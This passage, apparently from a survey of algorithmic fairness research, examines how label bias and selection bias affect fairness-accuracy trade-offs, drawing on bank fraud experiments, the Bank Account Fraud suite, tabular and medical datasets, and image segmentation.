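The equal-opportunity constraint raises the number of errors from 450 to 550 when they are counted against the employer's recorded data, but lowers it from 700 to 400 when they are counted against the true labels. For this reason, Favier and Calders consider the usual talk of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy self-contradictory. People who intervene because they believe the data are biased should not then measure quality by agreement with those data.

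In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested fair classifiers on synthetic data that had both true and biased labels. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate. Scored on the biased labels, fair classifiers sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. Scored on the true labels, they did better, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. The same happened with COMPAS records when the researchers treated recorded reoffending as the truth, equalised prevalence across groups by resampling, and added label bias. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) also found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on unbiased test data.

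Wick and colleagues then held label bias at 20% and made positive cases increasingly rare in the protected group's training data. Ordinary training became unfair to that group. Reweighing and a penalty on the gap in average scores both overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Only a method that measured the gap on separate, unlabelled data stayed close to parity. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that these extra data had to be fair already and that it was not obvious how to get them.

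The theorems explain why the penalty overshot, since correct scores have a gap in data with selection bias. They do not explain the result for reweighing, which should have worked. Favier and colleagues say in one passage that reweighing overshot and in another that it dealt with selection bias as predicted. This was not a clean test because of the added label bias, but reweighing also did worse than expected under selection bias in their own simulations. They suspect that the random forests they used respond weakly to weights.

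Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) found more favourable results in a larger comparison, *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*. They added Blum and Stangl's biases to the training data of five datasets in 110 settings. Many fair classifiers deteriorated badly, but reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's method and the reductions approach remained stable.

The case against the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on how the fair world is defined. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) suggests that conflicts between fairness criteria should also disappear on fair-world data, which is plausible if prevalence is equal across groups there. If the fair world guarantees only equal treatment, prevalence can differ, and demographic parity can then reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. Wick and colleagues saw this in COMPAS data without resampling, where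 fairness constraints lowered true accuracy until label bias became large.

### What someone still has to assume

The theorems of Favier and colleagues assume that bias depends only on group and true label. Favier and Calders call this unrealistic. An applicant with a foreign-sounding name may face more rejections than a compatriot with a common name, and police who heavily patrol black neighbourhoods collect more data on the residents than on black people elsewhere. Favier and Calders propose letting features change the probability of bias within a limit, for example by at most a certain factor, but they have not yet worked out the consequences.

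*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes a more flexible approach. The user describes how the bias arose, and the model trains using that description. In a test on face photographs, label errors were related to smiling, blur and high cheekbones. The method achieved part of the best-case comparison model's improvement. Accounting for only one of these attributes did not make the results fair, so the user's description has to be reasonably complete.

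Choosing an intervention also requires deciding what the fair world looks like. Reweighing assumes equal prevalence across groups, and *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulations to show who is harmed if that assumption is wrong. The harm is greatest for small groups with higher prevalence and does not show up in overall accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group of 200 and 40% of a group of 1,800 are truly suitable. Overall prevalence is 42%, close to the large group's. Reweighing lowers a 60% chance in the small group to 42%, but raises a 40% chance in the large group only to 42%.

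*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) points out that Blum and Stangl's fair world is ideal by construction, meaning that its most accurate classifier is also perfectly fair. The paper instead searches for an ideal distribution close to the observed one, so it doesn't need a description of the fair world in advance. However, the closest ideal distribution may not be the true one, and as with the hospital's X-rays, the recorded data alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

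## Experiments on bank fraud data with known bias added

Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown biases by adding their own. They assigned real applicants to invented groups, so they knew exactly how group membership related to fraud, and then measured how unfair the models trained on this data were.

### How the experiments worked

The data were more than 500,000 account applications that a large European bank received online over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. The models were trained on the first six months and tested on the last two.

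For each experiment, the researchers generated a column Z that assigned every applicant to group A or B. For the unbiased baseline, they assigned the groups by coin flip. To add a bias, they changed the rule, for example by putting more of the fraudsters in group A. They generated the column ten times for each type of bias, which gave ten datasets with the same applications but different group assignments.

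They then trained six algorithms that ignore fairness: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a neural network, and two versions of gradient boosting, XGBoost and LightGBM. They ran each algorithm with 50 different settings, with and without Z as an input, and trained 6,000 models in total for each type of bias.

The researchers set each model's threshold so that its overall false positive rate was 5%. For each algorithm and dataset, they selected the model that caught the most fraud, since a bank would probably deploy that one, and divided group A's error rates by group B's. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

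| Bias added | How they created it | Effect on group A |
|---|---|---|
| Group size disparity | A coin flip weighted so that A has 90% or 99% of applicants | None on average, but large swings between datasets |
| Prevalence disparity | Fraud is two or four times as common in A | More false positives, fewer false negatives |
| Class-conditional bias | Two invented features identify fraud better in B | More false positives, more false negatives |
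| Label bias against A | Some honest applicants in A are labelled as fraudsters | More false positives |
| Label bias in favour of A | Fraud is twice as common in A, but half of A's frauds are labelled honest | Error rates close to those of B |

### Group size and chance

When group sizes differed but nothing else did, the models had equal error rates on average. But individual results varied widely when one group was very small. The best model could look unfair to the minority on one dataset and to the majority on the next.

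To see roughly why, suppose the two test months contain 125,000 applications, 1,250 of them fraudulent, and a model flags 5% of honest applicants and misses half of the fraud in each group. The table gives the range in which a group's measured error rates would fall about 95% of the time.

| Group's share of applicants | Frauds in the test data | Measured false positive rate | Measured false negative rate |
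|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 625 | 4.8% to 5.2% | 46% to 54% |
| 10% | 125 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 41% to 59% |
| 1% | 12 | 3.8% to 6.2% | 25% to 75% |

With only 12 frauds, a model that treats both groups alike would fail the 80% rule on false negatives about four times in ten.

A gap like this can be a measurement error or a real fault in the model. A model without Z cannot treat random groups differently, so any gap comes from who happened to be in the test data and will probably disappear with the next applicants. A model with Z may have learned a chance pattern. In six months of training data, a group with 1% of applicants would have about 38 frauds, but it could easily have 30 or 45, so the model may learn to flag too few or too many of its members. Pombal and colleagues do not separate these two effects, which matters because more test data would expose a measurement error but would not repair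 a faulty model.

A bank does deploy one model, though, not the average of ten. An auditor who compares many small groups faces the same difficulty. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) estimated error rates for each combination of race and gender, and the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the groups' rates were not statistically distinct.

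Having few records from a group can also make another bias worse. In 2021 experiments on synthetic data, which Pombal and colleagues build on, Blanzeisky and Cunningham found that the fewer records a minority group had, the more models underestimated how often the group had a positive outcome.

### When fraud is more common in one group

To create a prevalence disparity, the researchers made fraud two or four times as common in group A as in the other group. If the groups are equal in size, doubling gives fraud rates of about 1.33% in group A and 0.67% in the other. The researchers had expected higher error rates in group A. The models did flag a larger share of its honest applicants, but they missed a smaller share of its fraud.

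These opposite movements can occur even when the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the group. In the earlier bell-curve example, the probabilities were exact, and a single threshold still gave the higher-prevalence group more false positives and fewer false negatives. Pombal and colleagues read the movements as a sign that the scores are not accurate probabilities for the group, but this doesn't follow.

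Two simple remedies, leaving Z out of the model and equalising prevalence, balanced the error rates. This supports the idea that knowing the type of bias helps in choosing a remedy, but the design of the experiment guaranteed that leaving out Z would work. Group membership depended only on the label, so the features of honest applicants in A and B differed only by chance, and a model could not use them to infer an honest applicant's group.

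Real protected attributes are rarely so isolated from other features. Dong and Quan (2026) point out in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* that mortgage payment history, credit limits and credit age can together reveal much the same information as a credit score that an insurer has removed.

The researchers also planned to test cases where fraud was twice as common in group A in only the training data or only the test data. They do not discuss these cases separately in their written results, but the proof by Asiaee and Aryan covers them. A fixed classifier's error rates stay the same when only prevalence changes, so a disparity in the training data is enough to produce the gap, and a disparity only in the test data does not produce one.

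### When fraud is harder to recognise in one group

To create class-conditional bias, the researchers kept group sizes and fraud rates equal and added two features, whose values they drew from a different normal distribution for each combination of group and label. On these features, fraudulent and honest applicants were far apart in group B but overlapped in group A, as if the fraudsters in A were better at imitating honest customers.

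Both kinds of error were now higher in group A. Prevalence was already equal across the groups, so equalising it had no effect. Leaving Z out widened the gap in false positive rates, although it had closed that gap when the groups differed only in prevalence.

An invented example with one feature, x, shows how deleting Z can backfire. Suppose the mean of x among honest applicants is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, while among frauds it is 2 in group A and 3 in group B. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The groups are equal in size, 1% of each is fraudulent, and the bank flags 5% of honest applicants overall.

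| Model | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Z | 6.7% | 3.3% | 69% | 12% |
| Without Z | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63% | 25% |

When the model can use Z, it flags people in group A above x = 2.5 and people in group B above x = 1.83, because a value of 2 is fairly ordinary for an honest person in A but suspicious in B. Without Z, it has to use a threshold of 2.34 for everyone. Honest people in group A are then nine times as likely as those in group B to be turned away, compared with twice as likely when the model uses Z. The model also catches slightly less fraud, 56% instead of 59%.

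A bank that removed age from its model as a precaution could therefore make wrongful refusals much less equal.

### When the labels are wrong

The experiments on label bias were meant to imitate selective labels. In the first, fraud was equally common in both groups, but the researchers relabelled some honest applicants in group A as fraudsters until the group's recorded fraud rate was twice that of group B. They changed only the training data. At a fraud rate of 1%, this requires mislabelling only about 1% of the honest applicants in group A, but half of the group's recorded frauds are then false.

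The resulting gap in false positive rates was larger than when fraud really was twice as common in group A. The models had learned to predict fraud more often in group A, but the test data contained no additional fraud there, so LightGBM's precision was lower in A than in B.

In the second experiment, fraud was initially twice as common in group A as in group B. The researchers then relabelled randomly chosen frauds in A as honest until the recorded rates matched, which is a cruder version of massaging. Models trained on these labels tended to satisfy both predictive equality and equal opportunity. The two biases roughly cancel out because an applicant in A with given features is about twice as likely to be a fraudster as a similar applicant in B, but only half of A's fraudsters are still labelled as fraudsters.

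The benefit depends on the size of the labelling errors. If investigators had missed three-quarters of the fraud in A, its recorded fraud rate would have been half of B's, and the models would have been too lenient towards A. So this result does not mean that a bank can expect its own labelling errors to make a model fairer.

Random relabelling is also a poor imitation of selective labels. A bank never learns the outcomes of applicants its previous system flagged as suspicious, and these applicants are not a random sample. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar filtering at the online marketplace eBay, where a rule engine and a screening model remove transactions before they reach the training data. The types of fraud that rarely pass these filters are therefore underrepresented. A more realistic experiment would withhold or change labels according to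 an earlier model's scores.

### Fairness of different algorithms

Random forests were the fairest models when group membership was directly linked to fraud, but the least fair and most variable under class-conditional bias. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that unfairness comes from the combination of data and algorithm rather than from either alone.

They do not explain the reversal. It may occur because a random forest usually considers only a random selection of features at each branch of a tree, so it often splits the data without using Z. It would then behave partly like a model that never had Z, which is an advantage under prevalence disparity and a disadvantage under class-conditional bias. Comparing forests that consider different numbers of features at each branch would test this.

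The ranking is uncertain because most results appear only in plots, and the written descriptions are hard to reconcile. According to one caption, logistic regression was the only algorithm with more balanced false positive rates under prevalence disparity than under class-conditional bias. But the same should be true of random forests if they went from fairest to least fair on that measure. The ranking may also be based on false negatives. The plots comparing algorithms leave out decision trees, which caught too little fraud, and XGBoost, whose results were identical to LightGBM's.

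The direction of the gaps is better supported than the ranking because it agrees with the calculations for prevalence disparity and class-conditional bias. However, choosing only the model that catches the most fraud may have hidden a remedy, since another of the 50 settings may have caught almost as much fraud with a much smaller gap.

### The Bank Account Fraud suite

The invented groups made the experiments easier to interpret, but they cannot show how a remedy works on a real attribute. The Bank Account Fraud suite, which Jesus and colleagues released in 2022, allows a more realistic test because it uses the age given on the application, which is related to other features as well as to fraud.

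To protect applicants' privacy, the researchers added noise to a bank's records, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and trained 70 neural networks to generate similar records. Twenty of the networks could not reproduce the monthly pattern of applications and fraud. The researchers used the best network to generate the suite's six datasets, which cover eight months and 30 features. In the table, "older" means applicants above the age cutoff of 50.

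| Dataset | Younger / older applicants | Fraud rate, younger / older | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 80% / 20% | 1% / 2% | |
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Two extra features make fraud easier to detect among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% in training, 1.5% / 1.5% in testing | |
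| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | The two extra features help in training but not in testing |

The generated records are less informative about fraud than the originals. At a false positive rate of 5%, a model trained and tested on the original data caught 75.4% of the fraud, compared with about 55% on the generated data. The numerical feature most closely related to fraud had a correlation of 0.090 with it in the original records and 0.050 in the generated ones. Gaps between groups may have changed too, so results on the suite are not estimates of how unfair the bank's models were.

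Jesus and colleagues trained LightGBM with 100 different settings on each dataset and divided the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had a ratio of around 0.3, meaning that honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be flagged as honest younger ones. In the earlier bell-curve example, doubling the prevalence gave a ratio of about 0.5, so the gap in the base data probably reflects differences in features as well as prevalence.

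Under Variant I, which has equal fraud rates, many models were fairer than on the base data, but their fairness also varied more. This fits the experiments with invented groups, where equal prevalence helped and small groups made results less stable. Variant I changes the test data as well as the training data, so it does not fully test equalising prevalence as a remedy.

In Variant II, fraud is almost five times as common among older applicants. The same bell curves would predict a ratio of about 0.2, but the models were about as fair as on the base data. Jesus and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The comparison uses only one sample of each dataset and has no error bars, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Still, it is a reason not to predict the size of a gap from prevalence alone.

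Under Variant III, the models caught more fraud because the two extra features are useful, but they were no fairer than on the base data. The groups have equal fraud rates in this variant, as in Variant I, where many models were fairer. The extra features are therefore a likely cause of the remaining gap, consistent with the experiments on class-conditional bias.

### When the bias disappears after training

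In Variants IV and V, a model is trained on six months of biased data and then tested on two months without that bias. The gap persists because the model still applies what it learned from the biased data.

Models caught less fraud under Variant IV than under Variant II, where the prevalence disparity persists. The bell curves suggest this is because models catch a larger share of the older group's fraud, and that group accounts for less of the total once the disparity disappears. Suppose honest applicants centre on x = 0 and fraudulent ones on x = 2 in both age groups. A model trained on the first six months would flag 8.7% of honest older applicants and 1.3% of honest younger ones. It would catch 74% of the older group's fraud and 41% of the younger group's. That is 69% of all fraud while the older group accounts for 85% of it, but only 57% when fraud is equally common in both groups.

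The false positive rates do not change in this example, so the bank still refuses honest older applicants at nearly seven times the rate of honest younger ones, although older applications are no longer more likely to be fraudulent. It also catches less fraud. The written results for Variant IV cover the loss of performance but not how the gap in false positive rates changed.

Variant V simulates fraudsters who learn to avoid detection. The two extra features help identify fraud among younger applicants in training, but no longer do in testing. The models caught much less fraud on Variant V than on Variant III, where the features remain useful, and were no fairer. This drop in performance was far larger than the one between Variants II and IV.

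Under Variants IV and V, several settings often combined fairness and performance better than the ones that had worked best on the base data. A bank that chooses a model using data from a stable period may therefore choose one that does poorly when conditions change. However, the suite includes only one change, at a fixed date, so it cannot show what happens when fraudsters keep adapting and the bank keeps retraining.

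### Evidence from later studies

Overlapping teams at Feedzai ran both sets of experiments on a single type of fraud, so independent results would be valuable. Later studies provide some support for the finding about prevalence but less evidence about the other types of bias.

*Fair for a few* measured how much more often models flag older applicants than younger ones in the base dataset. Before any balancing, the ratio was 16 for naive Bayes, 46 for a random forest and 53 for logistic regression. The last two ratios mean little because those models caught almost no fraud. When the researchers resampled the data so that half of each group's applications were fraudulent, the ratios for four ordinary classifiers fell to between 1.1 and 1.3.

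The reported precision does not fit the described test, so the results support equalising prevalence less strongly than they appear to. Precision after balancing was between 76% and 80%, but if only 1% of test applications were fraudulent, models with the reported accuracy could have had a precision of only about 4%. The researchers must have balanced the test data too, although they describe leaving it unchanged.

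In the same experiments, when the training data had a fraud rate of 1.1% in both groups, naive Bayes flagged older applicants 2.0 times as often as younger ones, compared with 3.0 times when the sample kept the original proportions. With equal error rates, the ratio would have been at most about 1.2. Equalising the fraud rates therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it, as expected if age is also related to the features.

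The age groups also differ from those in the original work. Both papers split the data at 50, but older applicants make up 23% of the base dataset in one and 4% of the training data in the other, where their fraud rate is 3.5%. The data give ages in bands, so the difference probably comes from where each team put the people recorded as 50. Results from different studies of the suite are comparable only if they use the same split.

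A medical study gives clearer support for correcting prevalence. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) predicted which patients would stop opioid addiction medication too early. In four algorithms, reweighing raised the ratio of false positive rates between age groups from 0.50–0.54 to 0.87–0.92. The ratio of true positive rates also improved, from about 0.7 to 0.85–0.97. Unlike membership in the invented groups, age was a real attribute that other features could reveal.

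No comparable experiment has tested the finding about wrong labels. *GFLC* (2025) compares two methods for correcting labels on the Bank Account Fraud data, but it measures group fairness by demographic parity, which can improve without the bank wrongly refusing fewer honest people.

The results in *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* are too inconsistent to count against the earlier findings. The paper appears to solve the suite's fairness problem, reporting a ratio of 0.99 between the false positive rates of the two age groups and a model that catches 91% of fraud at a false positive rate of 4.7%. The earlier models it lists caught at most 57%. But the same row of results gives a true negative rate of 53%. The false positive and true negative rates have to add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the true negative rate is right, the model flags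 47% of honest applicants, which makes catching 91% of the fraud much less impressive, and the reported accuracy of 98.6% is impossible.

More recent work has used the suite to test performance under changing conditions, without measuring fairness. Qu and colleagues trained a fraud detector on the base data and tried to improve it on all five variants with rules written by language models. At an equal share of fraud caught, the rules changed precision by at most 0.3 percentage points, and full retraining raised it by up to 0.7 points. But retraining usually lowered the share of fraud caught at equal precision. The detector used 30 features, so it presumably left out the two that create the bias in Variants III and V. Its results for Variants III and IV were identical, because without those features the researchers were testing it on the same applicants.

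## Experiments scored on data without the added bias

When Pombal and colleagues relabelled honest applicants as fraudsters, they changed only the training data. Several other studies use the same design, in which researchers split a dataset in two, add a known bias to the training part, train models on it and score them on the untouched test part. If the test labels were wrong in the same way as the training labels, a model that copied the mistakes would score well and the mistakes would go unnoticed.

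### Missing records and wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues applied this design to five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In the training data, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group at random or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. In the tabular datasets, a positive label is a good outcome, so changing one to negative resembles recording an honest bank applicant as a fraudster.

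The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. Proxy strength is how well a classifier can predict Z from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
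| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Adult (US incomes), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Crime (US communities), non-white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Adult (US incomes), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
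| Compas (reoffending), black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Missing records had surprisingly little effect on the gap. Removing 80% of a group's training records changed it by at most 0.03 in any row. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two rows, for women in Adult and women in the X-rays. Random forests did worse than logistic regression for women in Adult, and their gap grew from 0.10 to 0.30. One possible reason is that some feature values, such as "wife" in the family relationship field, hardly ever occur among men, so a model trained only on men learns nothing about those values.

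Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap for them. Only 7% of unmarried people in the data have a high income, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on both groups learns to associate signs of being unmarried with a low income. Random forests correctly identified 35% of the unmarried high earners when trained on everyone and 51% when trained only on married people.

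Wrong labels did far more damage per affected record. About 11% of the women in Adult have a high income, so flipping 20% of those labels changes only 2.3% of the women's records. Yet it widened the gap as much as deleting every woman from the training data. The model's threshold helps explain this. If a fifth of a group's positive labels disappear at random, a true chance of 60% looks like 48%, which is below the usual cut-off of 50%. Everyone whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5% moves from a positive prediction to a negative one.

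### Proxies and the spread of errors

Ceccon and colleagues left Z out of the models' inputs, so a model could treat the groups differently only through proxies. In the four rows with the strongest proxies, flipping all the positive labels widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47. In the other four, the change ranged from a drop of 0.02 to a rise of 0.19. The researchers also removed the features most closely related to Z from Adult and Folktables, one at a time, and label bias then had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence of the proxies' effect than a comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways. But each removed feature also carries information about the outcome, so the experiment does not fully isolate that effect.

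A useless model can also have a small gap. In Compas, where the proxies are weak, flipping all of the black defendants' positive labels left the gap almost unchanged, but the true positive rate fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for black defendants. The model could not easily tell the groups apart, so the wrong labels affected its predictions for both. A support vector classifier, another standard algorithm, predicted that everyone would reoffend, so its gap was zero, which satisfies equal opportunity. These Compas results are exceptions to Ceccon and colleagues' statement that unfairness grew with label bias across all their experiments.

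Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern in medical images, where wrong labels in one group reduced accuracy for that group more when the images clearly revealed group membership. Weak proxies therefore offer only partial protection, because they make it harder for a model to distinguish the mislabelled group, but the other group may share the harm.

### When leaving a group out looks better

If a group is absent from the training data, it has no labels to flip, so label bias cannot affect the model. The gap is smaller in the "whole group removed" column than in the "20% flipped" column for six of the eight rows, and the same for the other two. In a separate summary of these differences, Ceccon and colleagues list Compas and the X-rays as exceptions, which does not fit the gaps they report elsewhere.

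The difference is clearly larger than the variation between repetitions only for unmarried people, and for them removal narrowed the gap even with the original labels. The results therefore suggest that adding badly labelled records of a group can fail to help that group and sometimes hurts it.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that an organisation with few carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group should prioritise using them for testing over training. Without such records, it cannot measure how well the model works for that group.

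The experiments also remove people at random, so those who remain are still typical of their group, whereas real datasets often lose people selectively. In most of the experiments' datasets, a model trained on one group works tolerably well on the other, which may not be true for a disease that looks different in women. That difference is why the model in Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical heart attack example improved with more records of women.

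### Three ways to lose records

Legast and colleagues tested whether the way records go missing matters. They started with datasets in which the groups had nearly equal outcomes and treated these as the fair world. One covers 649 students in a Portuguese language course, where the model predicts who passes. Two others, with more than 7,000 students each, come from a science course and a social science course at the Open University. Boys or men are the disadvantaged group in all of them because they passed slightly less often.

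The researchers removed records in three ways. Random selection drops members of the disadvantaged group by chance. Self-selection drops mainly those with low scores, as when women with weaker qualifications apply for a technical job less often than men with the same qualifications. Malicious selection drops successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group, to make the difference between the groups look large.

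Random selection had almost no effect on the two large datasets, as in most of the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. It did some harm in the small Portuguese dataset, partly because it left less data and partly because it amplified the existing difference between boys and girls. Legast and colleagues attribute the harmless cases to nearly equal pass rates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing 80% of the women from Adult left the gap almost unchanged, even though high incomes in that dataset are nearly three times as common among men as among women.

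Self-selection and malicious selection were also mostly harmless in the large datasets as long as the features predicted the outcome well, because a model could then learn who passes even from a distorted sample. To make the task harder, the researchers kept only nine background features, such as region and previous education, and dropped eight others, including measures of online activity. Sex then became a useful clue, so the models relied on it more, and both types of selection made them less fair.

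When self-selection hurt the models in the large datasets, removing all the men from training produced models at least as good as those trained on complete data. This supports the advice to save scarce records for testing, but removing a group from training depends on having enough good data on the other group. In the small dataset, removing the boys did not restore the fair result.

Label bias was harmful under far more conditions. Legast and colleagues created it by lowering the scores of the disadvantaged group, adding some random noise and applying the usual pass mark:

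biased score = true score − β × Z × scale + noise

Z is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, and the scale is half the range of the scores. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.2 takes two points off every boy's grade. A boy with 11 points then fails while one with 15 still passes, so the wrong labels fall mainly on borderline cases. Ceccon and colleagues instead flipped labels at random. In both studies, label bias was worse than random loss of records, so the result holds for both ways of introducing label errors.

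### Which remedies worked

Legast and colleagues then compared eight remedies. Three are versions of the reject option, a post-processing method that changes only the predictions the model is least sure about. It turns some negatives into positives in the disadvantaged group and some positives into negatives in the other, until a chosen fairness criterion improves. Equalised odds post-processing changes predictions at random to equalise both error rates between the groups, and a calibrated version replaces some people's scores with their group's average.

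The table gives the researchers' summary grades in words. "Restores" means results came close to those of a model trained on the fair data, and "harms" means the remedy added significant unfairness.

| Remedy | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Reweighing | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Helps | Harms | Harms |
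| Reject option for demographic parity | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option for equal opportunity | Varies | Harms | Varies |
| Reject option for average error rates | Varies | No help | Varies |
| Equalised odds post-processing | No help | No help | No help |
| Calibrated equalised odds | No help | Harms | Harms |

Most of these findings fit the theorems of Favier and colleagues, which support demographic parity as a target under label bias but not, in general, under selection bias. Massaging makes the results worse under selection bias because the labels were already correct, so each label it changes becomes an error.

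The damage under self-selection also has a simpler cause. Once the weaker boys have left the dataset, the remaining boys pass more often than the girls. Massaging and the reject option still help boys, because the user has specified them as the disadvantaged group, and so widen the difference. Comparing the recorded pass rates before applying either method would reveal this problem.

The good results for unawareness should be read with more caution, because sex has little to do with the outcome in these datasets. Legast and colleagues expect the method to work less well where other features predict Z better. The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support this: their models never had access to Z, yet label bias still widened the gap for women in Adult to 0.55. Unawareness also did badly in the Open University science course under strong label bias. Men make up 82% of its students, so a model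 that ignores sex learns mostly from wrong labels and applies what it learned to everyone.

In a comparison that also used the original test data, Sharma and colleagues had already found that reweighing was stable when records were missing or labels were wrong. Error rates and fairness changed little as the bias grew, though they were not necessarily good. On Compas, reweighing was as stable as Jiang and Nachum's method and the reductions approach, but less fair than either.

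Ordinary logistic regression also stayed fairly stable, and it was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. When trained on the original data, it often had better accuracy and fairness than fair classifiers trained on the damaged data. Repairing the data may therefore help more than choosing a cleverer algorithm. Of the two versions of the reductions approach, the random mixture of classifiers was among the most stable methods, while the version that picks a single classifier from a grid was very unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness might help, but they do not test this. Legast and colleagues tested no in-processing methods, so their study cannot confirm the result.

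Sharma and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why reweighing is stable when records are missing. The theorem bounds a classifier's weighted loss on the damaged data between α²/4 and 4/α times its loss on the original data, where α is the share of the rarest combination of group and label divided by the share of the most common one. In Adult, high-earning women are about 3.6% of the data and lower-earning men about 47%, so α is 0.078 and the bounds are about 1/660 and 51 times the original loss. These bounds hold however many records are missing, but they are much too loose to account for the small changes in the experiments.

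### The same models scored on biased data

Legast and colleagues also scored every model on test data with the same bias as the training data, as most comparisons of remedies do. This often changed which remedy looked best.

For label bias in the Open University science course, the demographic parity and equal opportunity versions of the reject option gave the best results on fair data. On biased data, both seemed to lower accuracy without improving fairness. Massaging, unawareness and equalised odds post-processing looked good on the biased data, but scoring them on fair data showed a large loss of accuracy. If a model correctly predicts that a boy passes but the biased data wrongly records him as failing, the prediction counts as an error, so the models closest to the truth were bound to score badly on that data.

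With malicious selection in the same course, reweighing and unawareness improved both fairness and accuracy on the fair data. On the biased data, they appeared to reduce accuracy without improving demographic parity. Massaging and the reject option for demographic parity appeared to close the gap, but they had actually started to discriminate against women.

Label bias distorts accuracy and error rates, but it leaves the measured gap in demographic parity correct because that measure uses no labels. Selection bias distorted all five measures in the study, though usually less than label bias did. Legast and colleagues found no reliable way to work out the fair results from the biased ones.

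### Wrong outlines in images

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested label bias in models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a tumour. The labels are outlines rather than yes-or-no answers, and errors tend to lie along the edges. For example, annotators may draw looser outlines around moles on dark skin because the contrast is lower.

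In the main experiment, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for some of the women, leaving the men's unchanged. They scored the models by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area the two cover. When half of the women had wrong outlines, the true gap between men and women was 5.5 percentage points, but the gap measured against the wrong outlines was 11.4. When three-quarters had wrong outlines, the true gap rose to 17.0 while the measured gap fell to 10.0, so an auditor would have seen an improvement while the model was getting much worse for women. No fixed correction would have helped, because the measured gap was too large in the first case and too small in the second.

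| Method | True gap, half of women's outlines wrong | True gap, all of women's outlines wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Learned annotation styles, reference group chosen by hand | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Learned annotation styles, reference group chosen automatically | 4.2 | 16.1 |

When half of the women's outlines were wrong, fairness penalties, methods that hide group membership and standard methods for noisy labels left gaps of 5.5 to 7.9 points, no better than ordinary training. The method that worked learns a separate drawing style for each group, then applies the better-labelled group's style to everyone. Unlike unawareness, it uses Z during training to separate the annotators' habits from the faces. But someone has to know which group has the better outlines. When the program instead chose the group with the lower training error, much of the benefit disappeared.

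The advantage was also less consistent on other images. For skin photographs with natural differences between annotators, the method reduced the gap from 19.6 to 6.7 points, while a penalty based on demographic parity reduced it to 13.6. For images of cells, the new method reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 3.6, and the penalty reduced it to 3.4. So even in this study, standard fairness methods sometimes worked under label bias.

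Parikh and colleagues also looked for label errors without using the correct outlines, by finding pixels where a model confidently disagreed with the annotator. When none, a quarter and half of the women had wrong outlines, the suspected error rate for women was 3.1%, 9.3% and 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had then learned to draw them the same way. The check is therefore least useful when every record of a group contains the same mistake.

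Wrong outlines also made the model distinguish men from women more sharply in its internal representation of the images. Ceccon and colleagues found that strong proxies make label bias more harmful. The results on faces suggest that label bias can also make a model encode group membership more strongly, since telling the groups apart helps it reproduce the different mistakes in each group's labels.

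### Two biases that look alike

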